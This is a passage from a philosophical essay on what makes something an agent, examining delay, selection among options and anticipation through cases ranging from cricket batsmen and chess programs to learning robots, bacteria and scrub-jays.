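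The conditions that a conduit must meet are mainly about starting, selecting and changing. The time limit seems secondary, since a company that keeps messages longer than it needs to is probably keeping them for some other purpose. But the analogy with agency is limited, because the article is about when to hold a company responsible, and the company's staff can act whether or not it qualifies. A company that stores information for longer may still be exempt under separate rules for caching and hosting. At most, the law shows that its drafters, who had practical reasons to distinguish passing something on from taking part in it, didn't think a delay made the difference.

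### The batsman

A recording shows that waiting isn't enough for agency. The case of a batsman facing a fast bowler raises doubt about whether an agent needs to wait at all, since the batsman has very little time and the ball can still change direction when it bounces. For *Visual Reaction Time and High-Speed Ball Games* (1987), the psychologist Peter McLeod filmed international batsmen at high speed on a pitch prepared so that the ball moved unpredictably off the ground. They took around 200 milliseconds to begin adjusting their strokes, about as long as ordinary people take to react to something they see in a laboratory. Professionals also needed roughly as long as casual players to pick up the flight of the ball from film of a bowler. McLeod concluded that the experts' advantage lay in how they organise their movements and not in faster perception.

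A ball travelling at 30 metres per second covers six metres in 200 milliseconds, so a batsman can't respond to a bounce closer to the bat than that. If the ball bounces a little further away, he can respond, but seeing the change and starting to move take up most of the available time, leaving hardly any to compare one stroke with another. Yet he plainly hits the ball on purpose. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that every action needs a delay of the kind Mead described.

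This might not have troubled Mead. He distinguished two sides of the self: the "me", which a person can look back on and think about, and the "I", which responds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the "I" with a baseball player fielding a ground ball. The player reacts without reflection, a little differently every time, and finds out exactly what he has done only after doing it. Mead associates the "I" with freedom and initiative, so he made delay necessary for intelligent control but not for initiative.

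Defenders of the criterion can reply that the batsman made his choice earlier. Before the bowler started his run, the batsman looked at where the fielders stood and decided to attack anything short and block anything straight. The ball only determines which part of this plan he carries out. He is in the same position as the woman in the theatre, who has already chosen her exit.

This is a plausible account of batting, but it seriously weakens the criterion. The criterion counts only an interval *after* the stimulus as delay, which is why a mousetrap that has stood ready for weeks doesn't qualify. If preparation beforehand is enough, the batsman's readiness must differ from the trap's. The obvious difference is that the batsman prepared himself, whereas somebody else set the trap. But then, to tell whether a response is an action, one has to know how the system came to be ready as well as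 what it does when it responds. Two batsmen could play identical strokes, one because he had decided to and the other because a coach had drilled him until he couldn't do anything else, and only the first would be acting.

It is also unclear how far back the choice may lie. If this morning's plan counts, ten years of practice might count too, and so might choices fixed in advance by learning or evolution. This makes the claim that agents need delay very hard to test, because a defender can answer any example of a fast action by saying that the choice came earlier, without independent evidence that it did.

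A more modest reply is that the criterion applies to agents, not to each thing they do. The batsman takes weeks to decide whether to change clubs, so he has the capacity for delay even though his strokes are quick. This reply preserves the claim that every agent has that capacity, but it doesn't explain why the stroke is an action. To explain that, one would need to show how the stroke is connected with his slower decisions. It isn't enough that the same man makes both, because he also has a knee-jerk reflex, which isn't an action.

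### Lag and open intervals

In all these cases, the important feature of an interval is whether anything in it can still change the response. Lag is the time that passes after something has fixed the response. An interval is open if the system could still settle on a different response before the interval ends. A delay line, a circuit that outputs its input a fixed time later, has only lag, as does a burning fuse. For the person with the letter, the week is open until she makes up her mind. If she decides on Tuesday and posts her answer on Friday, the last three days may be only lag.

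*Latency and Human Agency* (2026) draws a related distinction for people who use machines. A message can arrive instantly and leave its reader hesitating over what it means, while a measurable delay may not matter if it doesn't interrupt what the person is doing. The article mainly warns that systems which predict what people want, such as a search engine that completes a phrase before the user has finished typing it, leave less room for hesitation and judgement. It identifies the important intervals largely by how they feel to the person. This is a less reliable way to tell lag from an open interval, because someone may feel undecided when nothing could still change their mind.

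A better test is to change something during the interval and see whether the response changes. If new information arrives on Monday, the person may answer her letter differently. A stored recording will play the same words whatever anyone says to it, unless someone erases it or records over it. Rain can put out a burning fuse, but it does this by breaking the process that leads to the explosion, and the fuse does not respond to the rain as information.

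The Venus flytrap is harder to exclude. One touch on the hairs inside its trap usually isn't enough to close it, but it snaps shut if a second touch follows within roughly half a minute. This meets the definition of delay, because after the first touch the plant has received a stimulus, its response isn't yet fixed, and what happens next can change the outcome without damaging anything. But the plant only remains sensitive during that time, and its response depends on whether the insect touches a hair again. Similarly, a combination lock can still either open or stay shut after the first correct digit. The kind of interval Mead had in mind also requires a process inside the system that works towards one response rather than another.

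That process is selection, so an open interval of Mead's kind can't be defined without it. Any physical process takes time, so a system that selects a response after a stimulus will always have an open interval, even if it lasts only a few hundredths of a second. For a particular response, requiring delay as well as selection therefore excludes only cases in which the system selected the response before the stimulus arrived. The prepared batsman and the woman who leaves the burning theatre both selected their responses in advance, and both are acting. A defender of the criterion would do better to treat delay as a possible sign of selection than as a separate condition, although Hunter's dogs suggest that even a five-minute wait is weak evidence of selection.

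## Selection among possible actions

If delay is only a possible sign of selection, then selection must be the main criterion that distinguishes a batsman from a mousetrap. Selecting requires available responses, or options, and it is hard to say what makes a response available.

### Options

One suggestion is that a response is an option for a system if the system would produce it whenever its selecting process favoured it. On this view, a system's options are not the same as the alternatives it considers. Suppose a woman at a bus stop is deciding whether to catch the last bus or walk home. If the bus has already left, catching it isn't an option, even though she is considering it. Conversely, a winning move that a chess player overlooks is still an option.

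In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, Christian List (2012) gives a reason to think that definitions of this kind are too broad. Suppose an obsession makes someone incapable of trying to do anything except one thing. She may be someone who would succeed in doing something else if she tried, but most people would say that she has no alternative. The definition therefore needs a second condition, that the selecting process would favour the response in at least some circumstances the system could actually encounter.

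A thermostat easily meets both conditions, since it can turn the heating on or off. So having options isn't enough to make something an agent, and how the system selects one also matters.

### Chance, rules and comparison

Roulette is an example of random choice. A process in the wheel settles where the ball lands, but the value of the pockets doesn't affect that process. If a customer bets a large sum on 17, the ball will land there as often as before.

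A lookup table is a list that gives one output for each input. Many chess programs play the first few moves of a game from such a list, called an opening book. The program chooses by a fixed rule, finding the current position in the book and playing the move stored with it without examining any other move.

Once the game has left the opening book, the program starts to compare possible moves and choose the one with the best score. If giving check scores 9 and taking a rook scores 5, it gives check, but it would have taken the rook if the check had scored 3.

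| | Roulette wheel | Lookup table | Searching chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the same input lead to different outputs? | In practice, yes | No | Only if it uses random numbers |
| Does it examine more than one alternative? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the result depend on how good the alternatives are? | No | Only through whoever filled in the table | Yes |

A system can compare alternatives while following a fixed rule. A simple chess program without random numbers always plays the same move in the same position, so it follows a rule, and comparing moves is one step in that rule. Its opponent may not be able to tell from the moves when the program stopped using its opening book and began to search. In principle, someone could run the search on every possible chess position and record the results. The list would be far too long to store, but a machine that used it would play exactly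 the same chess as the program. Whether a system compares alternatives therefore depends on what happens inside it, and anyone who thinks agency depends only on behaviour has to treat the program and the machine that uses the list alike.

If all three processes count as selection, the roulette wheel selects, and only the anticipation requirement rules it out as an agent. If selection requires comparison, as Mead's inner testing of responses does, the wheel, the table and the thermostat all fail the selection criterion.

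### Steward's open future

In a simple chess program, the position and the state of the machine determine the next move. The program may have compared thirty moves, but it could only have played one of them. If determinism is true, people's actions are fixed in the same way. One could object that nobody ever selects anything, since only one response was ever possible. The definition of an option given above doesn't answer this objection, because it refers to what a system would do in other circumstances, while the objection is about what could have happened in exactly these circumstances.

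The philosopher Helen Steward agrees that determinism would leave nothing for anyone to select, and concludes that there can be no agents in a deterministic world. In *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020), she argues that to act is to settle something that was open until then. She contrasts this with water's power to dissolve copper sulphate, which is "one-way" because the water can't do anything else when the conditions are right. A person sitting in a chair has a "two-way" power to stand up, because she can use it or not at that moment, given the same past.

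An agent doesn't have to deliberate to select an action. In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2022) counts absent-minded scratching as an action and extends agency to many animals. She is less sure about the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims using tiny hairs. If the temperature and acidity of the water and a few other factors determine all its movements, it has nothing left to settle and belongs with robots and self-driving cars. A cow wandering across a field seems different to her, because its movements apparently didn't have to happen in just that way at just that time.

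An open future can't be enough for agency, because then a lump of radium might be an agent. In her 2012 book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward allowed that radioactive atoms might have two-way powers, but she later called this a mistake. Water has the power to dissolve salt right now, because someone only needs to add salt for it to happen. But nobody can get radium to emit a particle at a chosen moment, so when it does emit one, it isn't exercising a power it had at that moment.

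This may explain why the emission isn't something the radium does, but it is less clear that it shows the turn is something the cow does. If nothing about the cow or its surroundings up to that moment accounts for its turning left instead of right, a critic can say that the turn was as random as the emission. Steward acknowledges that much more needs to be said about how something can happen neither by necessity nor by chance.

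The main objection to Steward's argument concerns the word "settle". Randolph Clarke points out in *Agency and Incompatibilism* that the word has senses compatible with determinism. If four dominoes stand in a row and someone knocks over the first, the fall of the third settles whether the fourth will fall, although this was inevitable from the start. Steward had replied that the third domino doesn't settle it *at that time*, because it was settled already. Clarke answers with the example of someone who reads about the Kennedy assassination and finally makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles what he believes, since he hadn't made up his mind before. If determinism is true, conditions in the distant past were already sufficient for him to reach this belief, but they settled it in a different sense.

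In her *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, Steward (2014) concedes that adding "at a time" doesn't solve the problem. She still thinks the ordinary concept of agency includes openness in her strong sense. She says this is an empirical claim and relies on both philosophical intuitions and evidence from developmental psychology, but doesn't claim the evidence is conclusive.

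Even if Steward is right about the concept of agency, it doesn't follow that there are no agents if determinism is true. When people learned that whales are not fish, they changed their view of what whales are but still believed that whales exist. Steward could answer that openness is much more central to agency than being a fish was to being a whale. Her standard is also impossible to check for a particular animal, because nobody can restore a cow and its entire past to exactly how they were and see whether it turns the other way.

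### List's two levels

List agrees with Steward that an agent needs more than one possible future, which *Agential possibilities* (List 2023) calls "forks in the road", but he denies that determinism removes them. According to *No easy compatibilism*, philosophers who combined determinism with the ability to do otherwise used to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are fixed, and many others found either denial unacceptable. List tries to avoid both by distinguishing two levels of description.

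A complete physical description of a person includes every particle. A psychological description is much coarser, so many different physical states can correspond to the same psychological state. Suppose that a woman likes tea and coffee equally, and that two slightly different states of her brain, B1 and B2, both count as wanting a hot drink and not having decided which. Suppose also that determinism is true, so B1 can lead only to coffee and B2 only to tea. Her psychological state is still compatible with both outcomes, so at the psychological level she has more than one possible future.

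List states this more exactly in terms of histories. A history gives the state of the world at every time, and determinism means that if two possible histories are the same up to some time, they are the same from then on. He then replaces each physical state in a history with the corresponding psychological state. Two of these psychological histories can be the same up to some time and then diverge, even though no two physical histories do. In the woman's case, both psychological histories contain the same undecided state before one continues with coffee and the other with tea.

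This shows that determinism at one level is compatible with forks at another, but not that the psychological level is the right one for deciding what an agent can do. List gives two arguments that it is. The first is that "can" is always relative to some constraints. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean that he could have done so given his capacities as an agent, not given the position of every particle. The second is that the best theories of human behaviour, such as decision theory, assign people several options. Adding or removing an option can change what these theories predict, even if nobody takes it. For example, an expensive bottle on a wine list can lead diners to order a middling wine instead of the cheapest. List thinks that we should believe in whatever our best scientific theories require. He accepts that a deterministic psychology would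 refute his view.

The main objection is that the fork appears only because the psychological description leaves out the fact that determines what the woman will do. Anyone who knew that she was in state B1 would no longer say that she might have tea. *Compatibilist libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information does bear on what is possible for an agent. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) presents a probabilistic model, based on assumptions he thinks List must accept, in which physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents too.

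List could reply that adding the fact about B1 changes the subject from what the woman can do to what her brain will do. But such forks are easy to find. Even if a roulette wheel is deterministic, a croupier's description of the spin is compatible with the ball landing in any pocket. List therefore also relies on the claim that explaining the woman's behaviour requires treating her as someone who chooses.

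He also considers the worry that, if both actions are possible, the one the agent takes is only a fluke. He answers that an action can be possible for an agent without being the one the agent endorses. Martin Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but he endorsed reaffirming it.

List's view is harder to apply to the chess program. Its opponents explain its play by referring to moves it could have made, and they could hardly play against it otherwise. But its play also has a complete and usable explanation in terms of its code, which is deterministic if it contains no random numbers. Nobody has such an explanation of what the woman does. The best explanation of the program seems to depend on whether one wants to beat it or repair it.

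A defender of the criterion may not need to settle whether the program could have played another move with everything else held fixed. It may be enough that the program would have played a different move if the comparison had come out differently. This distinguishes the program from a mousetrap, and it is easy to check by changing the scores and running the program again.

### A random walk before acting

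If an open future matters for agency, adding chance to a machine might seem to bring it closer to being an agent. *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence* (Briegel and De las Cuevas, 2011) introduces an artificial agent whose choices involve chance. It was meant to recall past experiences without immediately moving, which a simple reflex doesn't allow.

The agent's memory is a network of "clips", which are short remembered episodes, such as a sight or a movement. When the agent perceives something, the corresponding clip becomes active. Each active clip then activates another with a certain probability. This random walk continues until it reaches a clip of an action, which the agent usually performs. Briegel and De las Cuevas call the process projective simulation.

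Their example is a robot that guards a row of doors. An attacker shows it an arrow and then appears at the next door to the left or right. The robot doesn't know what the arrows mean, but it gets a reward if it blocks the correct door. Each link from a perception *s* to an action *a* has a weight *h*(*s*, *a*), which starts at 1. The probability of moving along a link is its share of the total weight:

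*p*(*a* given *s*) = *h*(*s*, *a*) ÷ (the sum of the weights of all links from *s*)

After each round, the weights change by this rule:

new *h*(*s*, *a*) = *h*(*s*, *a*) − γ(*h*(*s*, *a*) − 1) + λ

Here λ is the reward, which the robot adds only to the link it has just used. If it blocked the wrong door, λ is 0. The rate of forgetting, γ, is between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly every weight returns towards 1.

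Suppose the robot sees a left arrow for the first time. Both weights are 1, so it goes left with probability 1/2. If it goes left, gets a reward of 1 and forgets nothing, the weight of that link becomes 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, while the other stays at 1. The next time it sees a left arrow, it will go left with probability 2/3. Another success raises this to 3/4, and after 98 successes in total it is 99/100.

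So far the robot picks actions at random and adjusts their probabilities. Another version also remembers whether each link led to a reward the last time it was used. If the walk reaches an action that didn't earn a reward last time, or one the robot hasn't tried, the robot returns to the original clip and starts again instead of performing the action. After a fixed number of attempts, *R*, it has to act anyway. Once the correct link has earned a reward, the probability of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*R*. With *p* = 2/3 and two attempts, this is 8/9. In simulations, robots with two attempts learned faster than robots with one.

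This second version does have an open interval between stimulus and response, because the robot can reject a possible action and perform a different one. It judges each action by its remembered reward but doesn't rank the actions, so it does less comparing than the chess program.

*On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011) describes a more elaborate version in which the walk also creates and varies clips at random. Such an agent can simulate episodes that never happened, and so come up with possible actions that nobody programmed. This version best supports the view that randomness contributes to agency, because the randomness gives the agent more actions to select from.

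Selection requires variety in the actions tried, but that variety doesn't have to come from genuine chance. A robot choosing between two doors needs to try both, since if it always went right, it would never discover that going left is rewarded. It could try them in turn, or it could use the "random" numbers that ordinary computers produce by a deterministic calculation. If someone replaced these with numbers from a radioactive source, the robot would perform about equally well, and it would be strange to say that it had only then begun to select.

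The robot's record also improves as its choices become less random. If it never learned from rewards, it would keep blocking only half the attacks. List similarly argues that if a random physical event in someone's brain determined whether they had coffee or tea, the outcome would be due to luck rather than their control.

### Selection done in advance

After enough practice, the robot goes left at a left arrow almost every time, much as a lookup table would, but it learned to do so from its own successes. In other systems, something else selected the response beforehand. Evolution favoured bacteria that tumble less often while food is increasing, an engineer chose the thermostat's rule, and a training procedure set the connections in a neural network.

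Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of process. A *selection process* tries out many options, gets feedback on each, and produces one result at the end. A *control process* follows a single path, and every step matters. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it can't fly to several places and then choose the best. A chess program is also a controller in the actual game, where it can't take a move back, but it contains a selection process that tries out moves internally.

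Demski was responding to an essay that counts something as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. People design bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap isn't an optimizer on this definition because it doesn't search for anything. Demski doesn't object to this, but notes that the definition also excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals without any obvious search. He thinks that things become "agent-like" before they reach the level of a chess program.

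Search processes usually produce the most effective controllers, so one can ask whether the finished system or the earlier process did the selecting. Often they selected different things. By deciding how a chess program would score positions, its designer selected a policy, which is a rule for mapping situations to actions. The program selects the move by comparing those available in the current game. The designer never made that comparison and may have no idea which move the program will play. Similarly, parents who teach a child how to judge fruit don't choose which apple the child takes.

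Whoever filled in a lookup table may have compared the possible moves for the current position, and the table stores the result. But nothing has compared running with tumbling for the bacterium's current situation. The bacterium follows a rule that evolution favoured because it worked well for the bacterium's ancestors.

The robot at the doors suggests a way to tell these cases apart. In one set of simulations, Briegel and De las Cuevas reversed the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds. The robots went to the wrong doors at first but gradually adapted. The more forgetful ones adapted faster but never became as accurate. If someone had switched off a robot's learning just before the change, it would have kept going to the wrong door indefinitely. Before the change, nobody could have distinguished that robot from one that was still learning by watching them, although only the learning robot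 could revise its policy without outside help.

This test depends on what a system can still do, not on how it came to be as it is. That is an advantage, because a test based on history gives odd results. Suppose someone copies a trained robot's weights into a new robot. If a habit belongs to a system only when the system acquired it through its own efforts, the two robots differ in what they have selected, even though they will behave identically from now on. The view that the batsman's stroke is an action because he prepared it himself faces the same problem, since an exact duplicate of him would never have prepared anything.

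Some dependence on earlier selection is unavoidable. Demski points out that a powerful search has to be good at choosing which option to evaluate next, which is itself a control problem because every evaluation takes time. A program could search for the best option to evaluate, but if every such search required another one first, it would never begin. At some point it must follow a rule that it didn't select, and presumably a person must too. So even if evolution, training or a designer supplied the rule, the finished system may still select among actions.

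If every action requires a comparison, Steward is wrong to call absent-minded scratching an action, because someone who scratches her arm this way probably doesn't compare scratching with anything else. To count it as an action, a defender of this requirement would have to say that it is enough for the scratcher to be able to compare alternatives, for instance by stopping when she notices that her skin is sore.

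## Anticipation of what an action will bring about

A chess program can rank its moves only because it calculates what each would lead to, so its selection depends on anticipation. Scientists have long been wary of the idea of anticipation because it can sound as if something that hasn't happened yet were already having effects.

### Rosen's definition

In *Anticipatory Systems* (2012, first published in 1985), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen starts with anticipation in a strict sense, in which a system's present change of state depends on future circumstances. Science excludes such systems because the cause would come after the effect. But Rosen thought that organisms achieve nearly the same thing by ordinary means, because they use predictions to control what they do now. He defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both,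 and changes its state at one moment in accordance with the model's predictions about a later moment.

Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, turns this into an equation, which in simplified notation is:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *p*(*t* + 1, *t*))

Here *x*(*t*) is the state of the system at time *t*, and *p*(*t* + 1, *t*) is the prediction the system makes at time *t* about time *t* + 1. The prediction has two time arguments because what someone expects of Christmas Day may change between 23 and 24 December. Everything on the right-hand side of the equation exists at time *t*, so the equation doesn't require the future to affect the past. Chrisley adds that the equation must describe real causes inside the system, not just happen to fit its behaviour.

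When someone acts in anticipation of an event, their expectation causes the action, not the future event. False predictions show this most clearly. Suppose a woman hears a forecast of rain at breakfast and takes an umbrella because she expects rain, but the day stays dry. Her expectation made her take the umbrella, since there was no rain to cause it. The explanation is the same on a day when it does rain.

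Some writers on anticipation require more than this. In *Not Everything We Know We Learned* (2003), Mihai Nadin gives the example of people who start laughing before they are touched because they see that someone is about to tickle them. He describes this as an effect that comes before its cause. But the sight of the approaching hand and every earlier tickling come before the laugh. The touch itself isn't needed, since the person laughs even if the hand stops just short.

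Rosen's definition depends heavily on the word "model". Soto-Astorga and Letelier set out what he required of one in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*. A model captures only some features of the thing it models. A weather model is accurate if describing today's weather in numbers and running the model forward by a day gives the same result as waiting a day and describing the weather then. A model also has to run faster than the thing it models. A forecast for tomorrow that takes two days to compute may be accurate, but it can't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

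### Signs, forecasts and plans

Anticipation requires acting on a forecast as well as making one. An article from STIAS, a South African institute for advanced study, says that taking an umbrella because of a weather prediction is anticipatory behaviour, but that making the prediction is not enough. A computer that only predicts rain has a model of the future, but the model doesn't guide its behaviour.

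Reacting to a sign is harder to distinguish from anticipation. Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds* mentions a pet cat that runs to the front room when it hears its owner fumbling with keys. The sound reliably comes before the owner, but it might set off the running without the cat predicting anything, as a touch on the bait sets off a mousetrap. If the cat anticipates, the sound produces an expectation, and the expectation produces the running. Chrisley quotes Rosen as saying that in anticipation the actual stimulus is the prediction, not the data that went into it. As long as the sound and the owner's arrival always go together, nobody can tell the two processes apart by watching the cat.

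Planning requires more than anticipation. According to Science News' *Bird Plans*, researchers speak of planning only when an animal acts to satisfy a future need that differs from its present one. Someone who buys tomorrow's food on a full stomach is therefore planning, but a cat lurking by a mouse hole is not, even if it expects a mouse, because it is already hunting.

### A slow heater

Suppose a room loses one degree an hour and its heater takes an hour to have any effect. The owner never wants the room to be colder than 19 degrees. At noon it is 22 degrees. A controller that reacts when the temperature reaches 19 turns the heater on at three o'clock. No heat arrives until four, when the room is at 18 degrees.

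A second controller uses a small model:

temperature in an hour = present temperature − hourly loss

It turns the heater on when the *predicted* temperature reaches 19. That happens at two o'clock, when the room is still at 20, so the heat arrives at three, when it is needed.

An ordinary thermostat set to 20 would have done the same, so this result does not show that prediction helped. If the hourly loss is always one degree, subtracting it from the temperature only raises the threshold. But if someone leaves a window open and the room starts to lose two degrees an hour, a controller that measures the loss will act at 21 degrees, while the thermostat will still act at 20.

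| Controller | Lowest temperature, losing 1 degree an hour | Lowest temperature, losing 2 degrees an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts at 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Reacts at 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Predicts from the measured loss | 19 | 19 |

An engineer could still describe the predicting controller without mentioning the future, as a switch that responds to how warm the room is and how fast it is cooling. Any predictor can be described this way, because if there is no causation from the future, it responds only to the present and the past. So the description doesn't rule out prediction, but it means that one has to look inside the controller for something that represents the later temperature. The best evidence would be a controller that stored its forecast for three o'clock, compared it with the thermometer at three, and corrected its estimate of the heat loss. The stored number would be hard to interpret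 as anything except a prediction about three o'clock.

So far the controller has predicted only what will happen anyway, since nothing it does can affect the next hour. To anticipate the result of its own action, it has to predict further ahead. Suppose the heater, once working, warms the room by one degree an hour. At two o'clock, with the room at 20, the controller can calculate that the temperature at four will be 18 if it leaves the heater off and 20 if it turns the heater on. If it turns the heater on because of this comparison, its expectation affects its behaviour through a selection, unlike the climber's. Chrisley points out more generally that a system's output usually changes its surroundings, which then change its input. To predict what it will sense, the system must therefore predict what it will do.

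### The cat and the mouse

Long before Rosen's work, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow arranged kinds of behaviour on a scale that ends with prediction. Their essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), sorted machines and animals by the same tests. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an aiming device for anti-aircraft guns, which had to predict where an aeroplane would be by the time a shell could reach it.

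| Behaviour | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object doesn't supply the energy | A thrown object |
| Active but purposeless | It supplies the energy but has no goal | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | It has a goal but receives no signals from it once the movement has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
| With feedback, not predictive | It keeps correcting its course by its present distance from the goal | An amoeba following a source |
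| First-order prediction | It predicts one path | A cat chasing a mouse |
| Second-order prediction | It predicts two paths | A person throwing a stone at a moving target |
| Higher-order prediction | It predicts more than two things | An archer |

Rosenblueth and his colleagues called behaviour "teleological" if feedback from a goal controls it. They thought teleology had been discredited mainly because people had defined it as implying a cause later than its effect. Their definition does not imply this and is compatible with determinism.

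They say that the cat runs towards the mouse's extrapolated future position, not its present one. Suppose the mouse is four metres north of the cat and running east at three metres per second, and the cat can run at five. If the cat always heads for where the mouse is now, its path curves and it needs 1.25 seconds to catch up. If it heads straight for the point three metres east and four metres north of where it started, it gets there in one second, at the same moment as the mouse.

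However, the cat can take this faster path without predicting anything. The mouse stays due north of the cat the whole way, because both move east at the same speed. A cat that simply ran so as to keep the mouse in the same direction would follow the same line. The 1943 classification can't distinguish this cat from one that works out the meeting point, because it is deliberately based only on input and output. On Rosen's definition they differ, because only the second uses a model of where the mouse will be.

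Second-order prediction is closer to what the criterion needs. The path of the stone depends on how the person throws it, so foreseeing that path means foreseeing the result of one's own action. The scheme puts all prediction under behaviour with feedback, which is odd because prediction is most useful where feedback would come too late. The thrower can't correct the stone after letting go, so he has to predict its path carefully. The batsman also has to predict, because the ball arrives too soon for him to respond to its last few metres.

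The scale also measures how many things a system predicts, not how far ahead it predicts them. Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought the nervous system of a rat or dog probably couldn't make predictions of the third or fourth order. But an animal that makes one simple prediction about tomorrow morning would rank no higher than the cat, which predicts about a second ahead.

### Bacteria that prepare

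The bacterium among the test cases tumbles less often while food is increasing. To do this, it has to compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds earlier, so it needs a short memory. A rising concentration is a good sign of more food ahead, but the cell, like the amoeba in the 1943 table, can respond without predicting anything.

Other bacterial behaviour looks more like foresight. In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009), Mitchell, Romano and colleagues studied microbes in environments where one change regularly follows another. The gut bacterium *E. coli* encounters the sugar lactose early in its journey through the intestine and another sugar, maltose, about three hours later. According to *Biological Prescience*, its genes for digesting lactose respond only to lactose, whereas those for digesting maltose respond to both sugars. The cell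 therefore starts making enzymes for maltose before it encounters that sugar.

The link runs only one way, matching the order in which the sugars arrive. If each sugar had switched on the genes for the other, the cell might have been distinguishing them poorly. Mitchell and colleagues also examined bacteria grown in the laboratory with constant lactose instead of the usual sequence. These bacteria lost both the early response and its advantage, according to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*, which infers that preparing burdens the cell. This suggests that natural selection maintains the link only where maltose follows lactose. However, *Biological Prescience* points out that the experimenters didn't directly measure how much sooner the enzymes were ready.

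A second case in *E. coli* is less clear. *The cognitive cell* describes tests that imitated the bacterium's move from the outside world into a mammal, where it first gets warmer and then runs out of oxygen. According to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, either heat or low oxygen switches on the genes for dealing with both. Repeated heating while oxygen stayed high broke the link after some generations, much as constant lactose did. But because this link works in both directions, it reflects only that the two conditions occur together, not their order.

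Some microbes prepare for a change without any outside sign of it. Certain cyanobacteria take in nitrogen using an enzyme that is inhibited by oxygen, which their photosynthesis produces. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* reports that they use an internal clock to increase production of the enzyme just before dark, when photosynthesis is about to stop. The clock is a model of a sort, since it corresponds to the day outside, but it fails Rosen's requirement of speed because it runs no faster than the day itself.

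The Weizmann Institute announced the lactose study under the title *Bacteria can plan ahead* (2009). The test for planning reported in Science News, taken literally, would support this. A cell that meets lactose has no use yet for maltose enzymes, so by making them it provides for a need other than its present one. Hardly anyone thinks that the cell plans as a shopper does, so acting for a future need can't be enough for planning. The action must also depend on an expectation of that need.

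Rosen would have said that the cell has a model. He thought much of biological behaviour, perhaps most, is model-based, right down to the molecular level. *Feed-forward activation in a theoretical first-order biochemical pathway* (1996) analyses a very simple case, a chain of reactions in which substance A0 becomes A1, then A2, then A3. A rise in A0 would soon raise A2, but A0 also speeds up the enzyme that uses up A2, so the amount of A2 can stay constant. The relation between A0 now and A2 later is built into the chemistry, much as a loss of one degree an hour is built into the setting of the thermostat set to 20.

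In a preface to the second edition of *Anticipatory Systems*, Rosen's daughter Judith gives two reasons for thinking that such built-in arrangements really are models. First, they produce characteristic errors when the environment changes. Many garden "annuals" in western New York are perennials from places without a hard winter, and they go on flowering until the first frost kills them. Second, people can fool them, as growers do when they imitate the right conditions to make lilies bloom for Easter. But people can also set off a mousetrap with a pencil, or turn off the heating in a cold room by holding a candle under the thermostat. Any response that suited past conditions will go wrong in new ones, whether or not it relies on a prediction, so her examples fit equally well with the view that plants have models and the view that they react to signs.

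### Scrub-jays and tomorrow's breakfast

Western scrub-jays bury spare nuts and dig them up later. A bird that stores food while it is hungry may only be responding to its hunger, so in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007) tested whether the birds would store food for a need they didn't yet have.

Eight jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments and got breakfast in only one of them. Each stay lasted two hours, according to Science News Explores. For the rest of the day the birds could eat freely, but the experimenters had ground up the food so that the birds couldn't store it. On the evening of the sixth day the birds unexpectedly received whole pine nuts, which they could hide wherever they liked. They consistently put most of the nuts in the "no breakfast" compartment, according to Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007).

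In a second experiment, the places differed in the kind of food they provided. According to a summary quoted in MindBlog's *Planning for the future is not uniquely human, Scrub Jays do it!* (2007), the jays tended to store a given food where it wouldn't be available the next day. Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist who studies animal cognition, told Science News that these were the first results in any animal to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously".

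Grinding the food was a clever part of the design because it kept the birds in the breakfast experiment from storing nuts in either compartment beforehand and learning whether this helped them. Past rewards for storing there therefore can't explain their choice. By contrast, Clayton, Emery and Dickinson's *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* reports that jays store less of a food if it has regularly spoiled or disappeared by the time they return, which repeated disappointment could teach a bird to do without foresight.

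Other explanations remain. A jay might have stored food in one compartment because it had come to associate that compartment with hunger. The second experiment makes this less likely, because the compartments differed in which food they provided, not in whether the bird went hungry. A simpler rule of storing a food where the bird has found it missing would explain both results. A jay that followed this rule would be responding to what had happened on earlier mornings and need not expect anything of the next one. Evolution could well have favoured the rule, since it spreads a bird's supplies over more places.

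The birds' motives are uncertain too. They had been able to eat freely that day, so they were probably not storing nuts out of hunger. But jays also seem to have an urge to hide nuts, which hiding them satisfies immediately. If so, only their choice of where to hide the nuts needs explaining. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* interprets the result as mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the future, though it admits that nobody can ask the jays. The criterion of anticipation doesn't require imagining anything, so the jays could meet it without mental time travel, but it does require more than a rule about missing food. The result also comes from eight birds doing something their species does every autumn, so it is little evidence of whether jays can plan anything else.

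One could test the simple rule by teaching the birds that a blue light in the evening means the compartments will swap roles the next morning, again giving them only ground food during training. On the first evening with both a blue light and whole nuts, a jay that stores food where it has usually been missing would choose the old "no breakfast" compartment, while a jay that expects to be hungry in the other compartment would store the nuts there. A jay that chose the other compartment could still be using a more complicated rule, but it would be using something it had learned about the next morning, and it would never have been rewarded for storing nuts under a blue light.

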